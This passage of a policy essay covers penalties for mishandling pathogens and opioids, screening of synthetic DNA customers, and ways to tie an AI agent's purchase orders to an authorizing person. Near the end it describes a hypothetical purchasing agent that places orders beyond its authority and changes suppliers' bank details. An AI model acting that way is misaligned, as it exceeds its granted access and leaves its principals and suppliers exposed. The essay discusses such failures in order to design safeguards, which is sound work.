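Penalizing the organization can also discourage it from monitoring its employees. In an example from Arlen and Kraakman, five employees of a company break the law if nobody monitors them, and the government detects each offence with a probability of 1 in 5. The company can therefore expect to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the probability of detection rises to 1 in 2 because the company's records give investigators evidence. The expected penalty rises to one and a half fines, and the company must also pay for the monitoring. It therefore saves money by not monitoring, and a larger fine increases the saving.

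Arlen and Kraakman favour a large penalty with a substantial reduction for companies that monitor their staff, investigate and report what they find. The company should still pay something, or it would have too little reason to prevent the offences. The Justice Department's March 2026 policy also rewards reporting, but may go further, because it can let a company avoid prosecution entirely.

Threatening to close an organization may also backfire. Hamdani and Klement, who discuss the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, argue that very harsh penalties on professional firms may discourage monitoring for misconduct. A laboratory that would lose its certificate over one missing vial has a strong reason to avoid frequent counts. Officials could reduce this problem by suspending work until the laboratory fixes the fault, and by treating reported faults more leniently than hidden ones.

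### Texas A&M and the price of a suspension

The Department of Health and Human Services can impose a civil penalty for each violation of the select agent rules. The 2002 statute set the maximum at $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organization. Inflation adjustments have since raised these limits to more than $420,000 and $840,000. The maximum penalty for an individual could ruin most technicians, while a large university could pay the maximum for an organization fairly easily.

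In 2007 the Sunshine Project, a watchdog group, revealed that workers in Texas A&M University's biodefense laboratory had been infected with *Brucella* and *Coxiella burnetii*. CDC suspended the university's select agent work that July. According to CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008), CDC's later report described infections and exposures that the university had reported late or not at all. Arlen and Kraakman's example would lead us to expect such silence, but this case does not prove that fear of a penalty caused it.

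Texas A&M first proposed a fine of $10,000, according to The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*. In February 2008 the department accepted the university's offer of $1 million, then the largest penalty for select agent violations. Most earlier penalties were between $12,000 and $50,000, though the University of California's was $450,000, for shipping anthrax incorrectly. But the department had counted over a dozen violations at Texas A&M, so at $500,000 each it could have asked for more than $6 million.

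The university's new president said she had proposed such a large sum so that the work could resume sooner. The laboratory accounted for about 1 percent of the university's $570 million in annual research spending, so the suspension may already have held up more than $3 million of research. This delay probably put more pressure on the university than the fine did. The university planned to pay the fine from its research compliance funds, which might otherwise have helped prevent the next violation. The Sunshine Project's director doubted that $1 million would deter other institutions and thought bad publicity had been the heavier penalty.

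The department's Inspector General listed more than a dozen allegations, four of which name the university's Responsible Official. For example, the official allegedly failed to apply for a change to the certificate and failed to make sure that the university corrected faults found in annual inspections. The university denied liability but paid, and the Inspector General's entry mentions no penalty for the official.

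Later settlements were much smaller. In 2009 a Missouri company agreed to pay $110,000 over three unauthorized transfers of select agents, according to a later version of the Inspector General's list. It had also allegedly sent CDC documents showing that two of the transfers had not yet happened, although it already had the material. A Michigan laboratory paid $55,000 after allegedly giving access to someone who lacked FBI clearance and turned out to be legally barred from access, according to HHS OIG's *Michigan Laboratory Settles Case Involving Select Agent Regulations* (2017). The settlement was far below the maximum, even though the main purpose of the FBI check is to keep such people out.

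### Thomas Butler and the missing plague

In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a professor at Texas Tech University's Health Sciences Center, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. FBI agents arrived within hours. Butler eventually told them that he had accidentally destroyed the vials. Prosecutors charged him with 69 crimes, many of them unrelated to plague.

According to the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Butler* (2005), the jury convicted Butler on 47 counts, 44 of which concerned his contracts with drug companies and the Food and Drug Administration. In one arrangement, a drug company paid the university $2,400 for each patient in a trial and paid Butler another $2,400 under a separate contract that the university apparently did not know about. Only three convictions concerned plague. They were for exporting it illegally to Tanzania, breaking the rules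 on transporting hazardous materials, and making a false statement on the shipping document. The jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI.

The judge sentenced Butler to two years in prison, fined him $15,000 and ordered him to repay the university $38,675. Malakoff (2004) reports in *Butler Gambles on Appeal* that the judge had cut seven years off a possible nine. The appeals court upheld the result. Miller reports in *Thomas Butler loses appeal* that a committee of the National Academy of Sciences then discussed how to help him find a job.

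The financial penalty in this case was small enough for a professor to pay, so prison was clearly the heavier punishment. But the case is weak evidence about how to deter the mishandling of pathogens, because most of the convictions were for defrauding his university. The university learned of the split payments in July 2002 and investigated them itself. As the victim, it had little reason to keep quiet, whereas Texas A&M risked a penalty for every infection it reported.

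The case may also have discouraged scientists from reporting missing vials promptly. Butler's own call about the vials brought in the FBI, so a researcher whose freezer count comes up short today might spend a week recounting before telling anyone, which would be a mistake if the vials had been stolen.

### Rochester Drug Co-operative and its chief executive

DEA (2019) described the charges against Rochester Drug Co-operative, its former chief executive, Laurence Doud, and its former compliance chief, William Pietruszewski. The company supplied more than 1,300 pharmacies and had over $1 billion in annual revenue. It sold opioids to pharmacies that it knew were supplying people with no medical need for them. Its oxycodone sales rose from 4.7 million tablets in 2012 to 42.2 million in 2016. In that period it identified about 8,300 potentially suspicious orders and reported four to DEA.

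Better monitoring would not have helped in this case, because the company's compliance staff had already identified the suspicious pharmacies. One employee compared a customer to a stick of dynamite waiting for DEA to light the fuse. Doud told the compliance department not to report such customers. His pay more than doubled over the same years, to over $1.5 million. A company cannot easily discipline the person who runs it, especially while his decisions are raising its profits.

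The company agreed to pay $20 million, improve its controls and accept an independent monitor, and prosecutors deferred the criminal case for five years. The payment was at most 2 percent of one year's revenue. WXXI News' *Former Rochester Drug Cooperative CEO Laurence Doud convicted on conspiracy charges* (2022) reports that the company filed for bankruptcy in 2020. Doud had already left, so the penalty came too late to affect his decisions.

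A jury convicted Doud in February 2022 of conspiring to distribute the drugs illegally and to defraud DEA. He received 27 months in prison, three years of supervised release and a $100,000 fine, according to DEA's *Laurence Doud, Former CEO of Pharmaceutical Distributor, Sentenced to 27 Months*. The fine was less than a month of his 2016 pay. Pierson reported for Reuters that prosecutors had asked for 15 years, while Doud's lawyers argued against any prison time because similar conduct had previously led only to civil penalties. If so, earlier penalties might not have worried a chief executive much. In April 2026 his lawyer asked the court to end his supervision early, and prosecutors reportedly did not object (Lee, 2026, *Rochester Drug Co-op Doud Got 27 Months*).

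Pietruszewski pleaded guilty and testified against Doud. Appel (2023) reports that the judge spared him jail.

### The named person as scapegoat

Pietruszewski's position is a warning to anyone responsible for an organization's compliance. He had the title of chief compliance officer, but his boss wanted the orders to go out. If prosecutors had charged only him, the company could have blamed him alone and kept the chief executive who gave the instructions.

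Elish (2019) names this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*, an article about accidents with automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest to a complex system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it, and so protect the system's reputation. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to deal with a situation they did not understand.

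The objection applies to purchase regimes because the easiest person to name is often a junior one, like the safety officer who could not stop the laboratory head from using an unregistered room. Fining her would not change how the laboratory head behaves. It might even make the laboratory less safe if the university blamed her instead of fixing the locks.

One reply is to name the person who has the power, and to penalize that person only for failing to use it reasonably. An organization could write down what the official may do without permission, such as cancelling an order or taking away a researcher's freezer access. Investigators could then compare her actions with the powers she had. If her employer gave her duties but no powers, this reply does not justify penalizing her, and the employer should bear the penalty.

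### What British banks can and cannot show

The United Kingdom has tried something like this in finance. Under its Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016, regulators approve the people in the most senior jobs, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule, a regulator can penalize the manager responsible for that area only if it shows that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but dropped this requirement before it took effect.

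In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), one of the two regulators, about 95 percent of the firms surveyed thought the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. This is encouraging but rather weak evidence, since the firms were answering their own regulator and the survey could not show how they would have behaved without the regime. In a 2019 review, the Financial Conduct Authority, the other regulator, found that banks often could not explain what a breach of its conduct rules would look like in their own business, which would make it hard for their managers to prevent one.

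Penalties on senior managers have been rare. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a computer migration that had locked many customers out of their accounts. TSB itself had paid £48.65 million in fines. The crumple zone objection fits Abarca's case poorly, because he was a senior executive whose responsibilities included the supplier that ran the new system. Senior managers also need a regulator's approval for their next such job, so the risk to their careers may deter them more than a fine.

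Laboratories, like banks, divide work among people who can each assume that someone else has checked. A laboratory could easily copy the written statements of responsibility that banks use. But a bank has many senior managers to share the duties and deals with its regulators regularly. A small laboratory may have only one person who understands the inventory, and regulators may visit much less often. Serious pathogen thefts are also so rare that a few years of records would not show whether naming an individual had prevented any.

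The burden of paperwork matters too. In July 2025 the UK Treasury and both regulators proposed to simplify the regime, partly by requiring advance approval for fewer appointments. A large bank can spread the work over thousands of employees, whereas at Larkmoor the laboratory head would probably have to write the statements herself.

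## Checking that an organization is genuine: orders for synthetic DNA

All of these penalties work only if Larkmoor is a real company and the person who ordered in its name works there. Federal officials check both before anyone may buy a select agent, but a seller of synthetic DNA usually has to judge for itself, even though it earns nothing from an order it turns away.

A supplier of synthetic DNA builds molecules to a sequence that the customer sends. Short pieces can arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world, and gene-length pieces in about a week, according to the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025). Fast delivery is part of what suppliers sell, and a supplier that spends three days checking a customer loses much of that speed.

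### A false organization or a false member

A front organization can be a legal company. Larry Wayne Harris's laboratory existed only on stationery, but in most states anyone can form a company for a modest fee without showing that it will do any business. A supplier that looks the company up will find it, just as ATF would have found that a trust hiding a barred gun buyer was a real trust. The state's record proves that the company exists, but not that it has a laboratory or that the people named in the record are the ones who want the DNA.

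An impostor creates the opposite problem. The university is real and has an excellent reputation, but it doesn't know about the order. More research into the university won't help, so the supplier needs to confirm that the customer belongs to it, preferably through a source the customer did not provide.

A genuine employee may also order something for private reasons. Because the organization and the employment are both real, a colleague is more likely than the supplier to notice that something is wrong, so the supplier has good reason to contact someone else at the institution about a worrying order.

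Tests by auditors and researchers have shown that suppliers can accept institutional credentials too readily.

### What the supplier checks

Customer checks began as a voluntary practice. EBRC traces the first recommendations to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of suppliers, in 2009 and to HHS, the federal health department, in 2010. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American practice as the result of a series of reactive steps after scientists synthesized poliovirus in 2002.

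HHS replaced its advice in 2023. In April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) went further with a screening framework tied to federal money. As a condition of their funding, laboratories with federal life sciences grants or contracts were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework, according to ASPR's official page on it, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

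The supplier first compares the order with known sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. HHS (2023) wanted to expand this category from regulated organisms and toxins to every sequence that scientists recognize as contributing to disease or toxicity. If an order matches, the supplier should find out more about the customer, who may have a legitimate use for the sequence, since people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests need these sequences too.

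The identity check mainly concerns the individual. The supplier establishes who the customer is and looks for the name on sanctions lists. It can look for the institution on those lists too. Unlike the select agent program, it cannot search the FBI's databases for a felony conviction.

The usual evidence that a customer is affiliated with an institution is an email address at the institution's own domain, which suggests that the institution gave the customer an account. The address is weaker evidence of the customer's job, because a university may give addresses to thousands of students and visitors.

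Legitimate use depends on both the individual and the institution. A virologist who has published ten papers on poxviruses has an obvious use for a poxvirus gene. A botanist at the same university would need to explain the order, even though the botanist's identity and affiliation are just as genuine. The supplier can search for the individual's papers and patents and check whether the institution does this kind of work.

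If doubts remain, the supplier follows up with the customer or the institution before deciding whether to ship. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), the 2024 framework required suppliers to verify both the individual and the institution, except when a sequence technically counted as being of concern but posed no known risk. This exception is sensible because it leaves suppliers more time for necessary checks.

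At Larkmoor, the purchasing clerk's name would be on the order. The clerk has no publications and no scientific use for the DNA, so the supplier needs to ask about the laboratory head who will use it. (If Larkmoor's AI agent sent the order, the supplier would have even less to go on until it found a person to ask about.)

Even reputable customers sometimes face these questions. In June 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, ordered DNA for tests that detect mpox, smallpox and related viruses. The supplier flagged the smallpox sequence and required follow-up screening. NIST sent the same order to other suppliers and found that the process varied by supplier. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argues for more consistent customer verification and for rules that auditors enforce.

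### Cheaper checks with AI

Checking customers is the expensive part of screening. Acelas's funding proposal, *AI to screen DNA orders*, cites a 2015 estimate that following up with the customers behind flagged orders took 87 percent of all screening time. Free software can compare sequences, but somebody has to read the customer's papers and look up the institution. IFP points out that the supplier bears this cost while others get most of the benefit.

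*AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026) summarizes a study in which Acelas, Palya and colleagues tested whether AI models could screen customers. They wrote up 41 customer profiles and paired each with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. Five language models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, GLM 4.6 and MiniMax M2) and a group of human screeners then investigated the customers.

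The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to publication databases and a sanctions list, was right 90 percent of the time overall, against about 80 percent for the human screeners. That gap is not very secure, because there were only 41 profiles, and if each counted once, the difference would be about four customers. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

The difference in cost is much larger. Screening a customer cost $14.04 by hand and $1.18 with AI, including a person's time to review the AI's report. The study valued human time at $54 an hour, so the manual check took roughly 16 minutes. But Acelas's funding proposal mentions companies that spend several hours on a flagged order. The study probably left out much of what makes real cases slow, such as waiting for a biosafety officer to call back.

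Gathering the information with AI cost an average of $0.23 per customer. If that average and the $1.18 cover the same work, about $0.95 was left for human review, which pays for about one minute. Acelas and colleagues want a person to make the final decision on whether to ship. A minute may be enough to review a well-known professor, but it is little time to assess an unfamiliar company, and a reviewer who usually finds the AI's report correct may stop thinking about it.

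The models also missed more warning signs in the email checks for Chinese customers than for others, largely because researchers in China more often use personal addresses. It would be better for suppliers to confirm these researchers' affiliations in some other way than to treat every personal address as suspicious, which would burden many honest scientists for following a local habit.

With access to the specialized databases, the models did better on most tasks but worse at finding a customer's earlier work. They ran fewer web searches, so they missed patents and news articles that the academic databases don't include. This is a particular problem for companies, which may have patents and press coverage but no papers.

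### The policy of November 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace the 2024 framework within 90 days. The Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) asked in June 2026 whether OSTP had done so. The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline.

The new policy, like the old framework, applies to organizations that receive federal life sciences funding. They must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from "Adherent Suppliers". The Nuclear Threat Initiative's analysis *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* lists the requirements for these suppliers. They must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) through a screening service that NIST has verified, verify their customers, report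 flagged orders and keep their records for at least eight years.

The 2024 framework was already a condition of funding, so *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy, slightly overstates the change when it describes a move from voluntary practice to a firm requirement. The bigger change is that suppliers are no longer left largely to vouch for themselves. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, explains that NIST will set the standards and verify the screening services, while HHS will keep a public list of Adherent Suppliers.

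A laboratory that has to use these suppliers needs the list. But IFP had argued a few months earlier against publishing such lists, because they also reveal which suppliers may not screen. It preferred a national mandate, under which an attacker would have to assume that any supplier in the country might be screening.

The penalties fall on the buyer. An organization that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so a university has a strong reason to control who orders DNA in its name. The policy doesn't apply to Larkmoor if the company is privately funded, and in that case gives it no such reason.

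Benchtop machines need a different check, since a supplier may verify the buyer once and never learn who uses the machine afterwards. The 2024 framework addressed this partly by requiring the institution to help keep the machine away from anyone without a legitimate use. Under the new policy, the machine must block any job that a verified screening service has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told reporters that the policy covers only new machines, although it encourages manufacturers to buy back old ones.

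The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days and will be fully in force in October 2027. Until then, a laboratory may deal with suppliers that no one has verified. 王 reports that Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move to verification but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. A later administration could revise the policy without asking Congress.

### Bills in Congress and the European Union

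The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, would cover private buyers too. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced it on January 29, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. A related bill, H.R. 10197, followed in the House on August 31 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). On November 12, NTI described both as unfinished business and hoped for a combined law early in the next Congress. Bills that haven't passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

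The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to write rules. Suppliers would have to verify "the identity and legitimacy of customers", regardless of who funded the research. Auditors would test suppliers at random. A supplier that broke the rules could owe up to $500,000 if it was an individual and $750,000 otherwise. These penalties fall mainly on the seller, whereas the November policy takes funding away from the buyer. Penalizing the seller works better if the buyer is a front organization, because a front has no grants to lose and may disappear before anyone looks for it.

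The European Union's Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, would also introduce screening. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve it before it becomes law. IFP describes it as a largely deregulatory package that still makes synthesis screening a core security provision.

American rules may affect European suppliers in the meantime. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that conditions on access to the US market could spread screening abroad without a treaty. IFP describes a supplier in Germany that started using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. The effect is probably weaker for suppliers with few customers seeking US funding.

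### A start-up without a publication record

Suppose two scientists leave Larkmoor and start a vaccine company. In its first month, they order a gene from a dangerous virus. The company is in the state's records and the founders' email addresses match its website, but the founders set all of this up themselves, so neither fact is independent evidence that the company is genuine. A university email address is more useful because someone other than the customer controls the domain.

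The supplier therefore has to look at the founders as individuals. If they published papers at Larkmoor, it can check those and perhaps call a former colleague. It can also look for evidence from people with something to lose by being wrong, such as an investor or the landlord of a shared laboratory. A front organization would find this evidence harder to produce than a website, though none of it proves the company is honest.

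S. 3741 would let suppliers offer a faster review to institutions with "demonstrated records of legitimacy". This is reasonable, since suppliers have had many chances to find a problem with a university that has ordered DNA for twenty years. But a start-up without such a record would wait longer than the university for the same gene. The faster review should cover only the institution. An impostor could try to use the university's record, so the supplier would still need to confirm that the customer works there.

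### An independent researcher

A retired virologist with forty papers wants to continue her work in a rented laboratory. Her identity and expertise are easier to verify than those of the start-up's founders, but she has no institution. The 2024 framework, read literally, would have left her unable to pass verification for a sequence of concern, because it required suppliers to verify the institution as well as the individual.

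Her publications can show that she is a scientist, but they can't fully replace an institution. An institution may have a biosafety officer who can answer a supplier's questions, and it can take over any samples she leaves behind.

A supplier could reasonably sell an independent researcher ordinary sequences after a basic check and ask her to find a host laboratory for the few that raise concern. The host would have to agree to store the material and take responsibility for it, since a courtesy title and an email address would add very little assurance. Some independent researchers will not find a host, so some useful work will probably not happen. That loss seems acceptable for the most dangerous sequences but not for the rest.

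### A reseller ordering for someone else

Suppose a distributor orders the gene for one of its customers. The distributor is a real company with a long record, and the employee who placed the order does work there. The supplier could verify both facts and still know nothing about who will use the gene.

Under HHS's 2023 guidance, as ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening* summarizes it, suppliers and third-party vendors verify each recipient of a sequence of concern, and everyone involved records each transfer of the material. An investigator could then follow the records from the supplier to the end user. The chain of checks fails if one party skips its check, and the supplier may have no way of finding out.

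Contract laboratories raise the same problem less obviously. The 2024 framework treated a contract research firm that did not sell synthetic DNA as a customer. Such a firm may use the DNA itself, in its own building, but on the instructions of a client the supplier doesn't know. Verifying the firm shows where the material will be, much as a DEA registration does, but not who wanted the experiment.

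The November policy allows suppliers and third-party vendors to meet its requirements individually or jointly. A distributor could presumably check the final customer while the supplier screened the sequence, as long as each knew its part. S. 3741 is weaker on this point because it expressly covers resellers of synthesis machines, but for the DNA itself covers only someone who "synthesizes and sells" it. A distributor that bought finished DNA and resold it would apparently not have to verify its customers. NTI wants the final law to include every reseller, which would close this gap.

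## Tying an AI agent's order to a person or an organization

When Larkmoor's AI agent orders a gene, the supplier has much the same problem as with a distributor, because the order doesn't come from the person who wants the material. A distributor, as a company, can promise to check its customers and pay damages if it doesn't, but an AI agent can do neither. Somebody at Larkmoor therefore has to attach a person's name to the order before it goes out.

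### What agents do in laboratories

The most familiar use of AI agents in research is planning experiments. In May 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit research group, described a system called Robin. It proposed an existing drug as a treatment for a common cause of blindness, planned the experiments and analysed the results. People did the laboratory work, so no experiment ran until a person agreed to do it.

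Some systems also run the equipment. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, reported connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The model designed more than 36,000 reactions for making proteins without living cells, and robots carried them out. People still handled reagents and helped improve the protocols, but they could hardly have approved each reaction.

Companies can also rent such equipment. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Viral Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Thottunkal, 2026) describes cloud laboratories, where customers run experiments through a web browser at any hour. One of them, Emerald Cloud Lab, has more than 100 automated instruments. Thottunkal argues that remote access makes it harder to screen customers and verify their identities. An agent with a login might also get an experiment done without buying anything in its user's name, if the cloud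 laboratory supplied the material from its own stock.

Placing an order is technically simpler than running a robot, since the agent needs only a supplier account and a way to pay. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposal for checking what an agent may do, lists agent purchasing protocols from Google, from Visa, and from OpenAI with the payments company Stripe. These protocols are for general shopping, but a laboratory supplier could presumably adopt them.

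The law requires a person's approval at only a few points. The registrant, or someone with the registrant's power of attorney, must sign DEA's order form for Schedule I and II drugs, so an AI agent could fill in the form but not sign it. For most ordinary supplies, the company decides whether a person has to approve the order.

### Software as its user's instrument

In law, an "agent" acts for another party, called the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, requires both to be persons, meaning individuals, organizations or other bodies that can have legal rights and duties. A computer program can't have legal rights or duties, so the Restatement treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it. If the program malfunctions in a way nobody foresaw, the user is in the same position as the user of any other faulty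 tool.

An order from Larkmoor's AI agent is therefore legally closer to a letter from Larkmoor's office printer than to an order from its clerk. When a clerk places an order, the supplier can rely on the doctrine of apparent authority. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) explain in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that a principal can be responsible for something its agent had no permission to do, if a reasonable outsider would have thought the agent had permission. They say it is uncertain how courts will adapt such doctrines to AI systems, because concepts such as intent and consent are hard to apply to software.

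Air Canada has already tried to treat its online chatbot as a separate party, arguing that the airline was not liable for what the chatbot had told a customer. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which 49 states have adopted according to South and colleagues, is more specific about purchases. It defines an "electronic agent" as, roughly, a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Two sections matter most here:

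- Section 14 allows two electronic agents to form a contract for their users, even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent and an individual can also form one.
- Section 9 attributes an electronic record, such as an order, to a person if it was that person's act. Any kind of evidence can prove this, including evidence that a security procedure reliably identifies the sender.

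The drafters' comment on section 9 gives an example much like Larkmoor's, in which a company's computer automatically orders goods when the stock records reach a set level. The order counts as the company's act. But that computer follows a fixed rule, whereas an AI agent might order a drug that no rule mentioned. The Restatement's approach suggests that Larkmoor would still have to bear the consequences, but this is less certain than in the drafters' example.

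Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and how much of the fault lies with others. If Larkmoor's agent ordered a toxin that injured a delivery driver, Larkmoor could not escape the driver's claim by blaming the agent, but it could argue that the supplier had packed the box badly.

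### A binding order from an unvetted buyer

These rules mostly settle who has to pay. Suppose the agent orders a regulated amount of a listed toxin and Larkmoor has no select agent certificate. Under UETA, Larkmoor could not deny that the order was its own, but it would still be unregistered, and the FBI would still not have checked its owner or laboratory head. A court would probably refuse to enforce a contract for an illegal transfer anyway.

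UETA also doesn't require anyone to identify an individual. A company is a "person" under the Act, so the supplier only has to trace the order to Larkmoor. That is sensible for an unpaid bill, since the supplier wants the company's money and doesn't need to know who wanted the goods. The select agent and machine gun rules, however, depend on individuals' names.

Contract law may also act too late. South and colleagues describe a UETA rule for parties that have agreed on a procedure for catching errors. If one side skips it and an error gets through, the other may be able to avoid the consequences. Suppose a supplier agrees to telephone Larkmoor about any order for more than ten vials of sedative, then ships a mistaken order for a hundred without calling. Larkmoor may not have to pay, but the vials will already have been delivered.

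The gap may be larger in criminal law. Respondeat superior starts with something an employee did, so if the AI agent chose the item itself, a prosecutor may find no employee whose act or knowledge could count as Larkmoor's. AB 316 does not fill this gap, because it concerns claims by people who were harmed.

### An identifier, a credential, limits and a log

Engineers have proposed ways to link an agent's order to a person. The simplest is to give the agent an identifier. If Larkmoor ran five copies of the same model for different jobs, investigators would need to know which copy sent the order. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances of AI systems. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) describes the shared systems that agents would need, including ways to attribute an agent's actions to its user and to remedy harm. NIST's *Back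 to the Future*, a post from August 2026, also recommends that agents have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of whoever operates them.

An identifier shows which agent sent the order but not whether anyone authorized it. For that, South and colleagues propose a signed credential, which builds on the technology that lets people use one account to log in to many websites. At Larkmoor it would work roughly like this:

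1. The laboratory head logs in to an identity provider, a service that vouches for accounts. It issues an ID token, a small signed file that identifies her.
2. She registers the AI agent with the provider, and the agent gets a token of its own. This can include details such as the agent's known limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token, which refers to both of the other tokens and states what the agent may do and when the permission ends.
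4. The agent presents the tokens with its order, and the supplier checks them with the provider before accepting it.

If anyone alters the delegation token, her signature no longer matches. The arrangement also lets the identity provider follow an agent from one website to another, which South and colleagues see as a privacy risk. For dangerous purchases, creating such a record is part of the purpose.

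The credential's usefulness depends on the limits in it. If the laboratory head writes "order whatever the animal work needs, but nothing too hazardous", two AI systems might well disagree about what that allows. South and colleagues recommend precise rules that ordinary software can enforce, such as a list of permitted items. An AI model can draft these rules from her plain instructions, as long as she reviews them. Because a dangerous item can be cheap, spending limits are less useful here than for holiday bookings, and limits on items and quantities matter more.

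Agents that work at the same time can also exceed a limit together. Suppose Larkmoor allows ten vials a month, and two agents each try to order six. If both check the limit before either order goes through, both will find ten available and Larkmoor will get twelve. *Provable Authority* describes a system that avoids this by reserving part of the allowance before it issues a single-use credential. Once the system reserves six vials for the first agent, only four are left, so the second agent's order fails.

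Limits can also depend on earlier actions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of this research, describes a system called Bounded Agents that keeps a history of each session and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. Such a system might catch an agent ordering several harmless-looking DNA fragments that fit together, but only if someone had listed that combination as prohibited and the agent placed all the orders in the same session.

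Finally, a log records what the agent did and on whose authority. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper from February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues ask how to make such logs tamper-proof and how to tie each action to a human authorization. It would help if the supplier kept its own copy, so that Larkmoor could not quietly change the only record.

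### From the laboratory head to the supplier

Suppose the laboratory head wants two vials of the sedative. She tells Larkmoor's main agent, which passes the job to a sub-agent that compares suppliers and sends the order. The order can lose its link to her at each hand-off.

The link between an order and a person may fail at the start if a buyer gives the main agent her own password, which NIST says has quickly become common practice. The supplier's records would then show that she placed the order herself, and she would have trouble proving otherwise. With a shared account, the records don't identify anyone in particular. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that a company has hurriedly connected to an existing software account with broad permissions. The agent has no sponsor, a named human who accepts responsibility for what it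 does. Within two weeks it has placed orders beyond its authority and changed suppliers' bank details. A real company in a hurry could easily make the same mistake.

A valid signature from the laboratory head also doesn't show that she had the right to buy the drug for Larkmoor. *Provable Authority* proposes that the system check each order against the company's own record of who may approve what. If Larkmoor revoked her purchasing authority yesterday, a credential she signed last month should no longer work.

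The main agent then has to pass on some of its authority. If it copies its access key to the sub-agent, the supplier cannot tell the two apart, or tell either from a thief, because this kind of key works for anyone who has it. A better credential cryptographically prevents an agent from passing on more authority than it received. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that an AI model may still choose how much to pass on within that limit. South and colleagues suggest that the sub-agent restate its permissions in precise terms for the user or the main agent to approve. Approval by the main agent gives less assurance, because if it misunderstood the laboratory head, it might approve permissions that repeat the mistake.

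Shared sub-agents need extra care when someone leaves. The survey describes another system, VERA, that lets a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one independent authorization remains valid. If two laboratory heads use the same purchasing agent and one resigns, the agent can keep working for the other. But Larkmoor would need to record which head authorized each order, or the departed head's purchases might continue under her colleague's name.

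The link to a person or organization may be lost at the supplier because the order form has no place for it. A website that accepts only an account number and a delivery address will discard everything the laboratory head signed. The supplier also has to decide whether to trust an identity provider it has never dealt with. NIST's project won't help much with this at first, because Booth and colleagues limit it to agents inside a company's own systems and exclude external agents from untrusted sources. To the supplier, an unfamiliar customer's agent is one of these external agents. The project is still at an early stage and is eventually meant to produce a practical guide. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued NIST's series of posts on October 27.

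Larkmoor could try to repair a broken link by asking the laboratory head to approve every order just before it goes out. NIST warns that people who get too many such requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. If she approved forty orders a day for gloves and pipette tips, she might approve the forty-first, for a toxin, just as quickly. Larkmoor would do better to ask her only about the few items that could do serious harm.

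### What a valid signature leaves open

If every link is valid, the supplier can confirm that an AI agent sent the order, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person allowed it to buy the item, but the supplier still cannot tell whether the person wanted this order.

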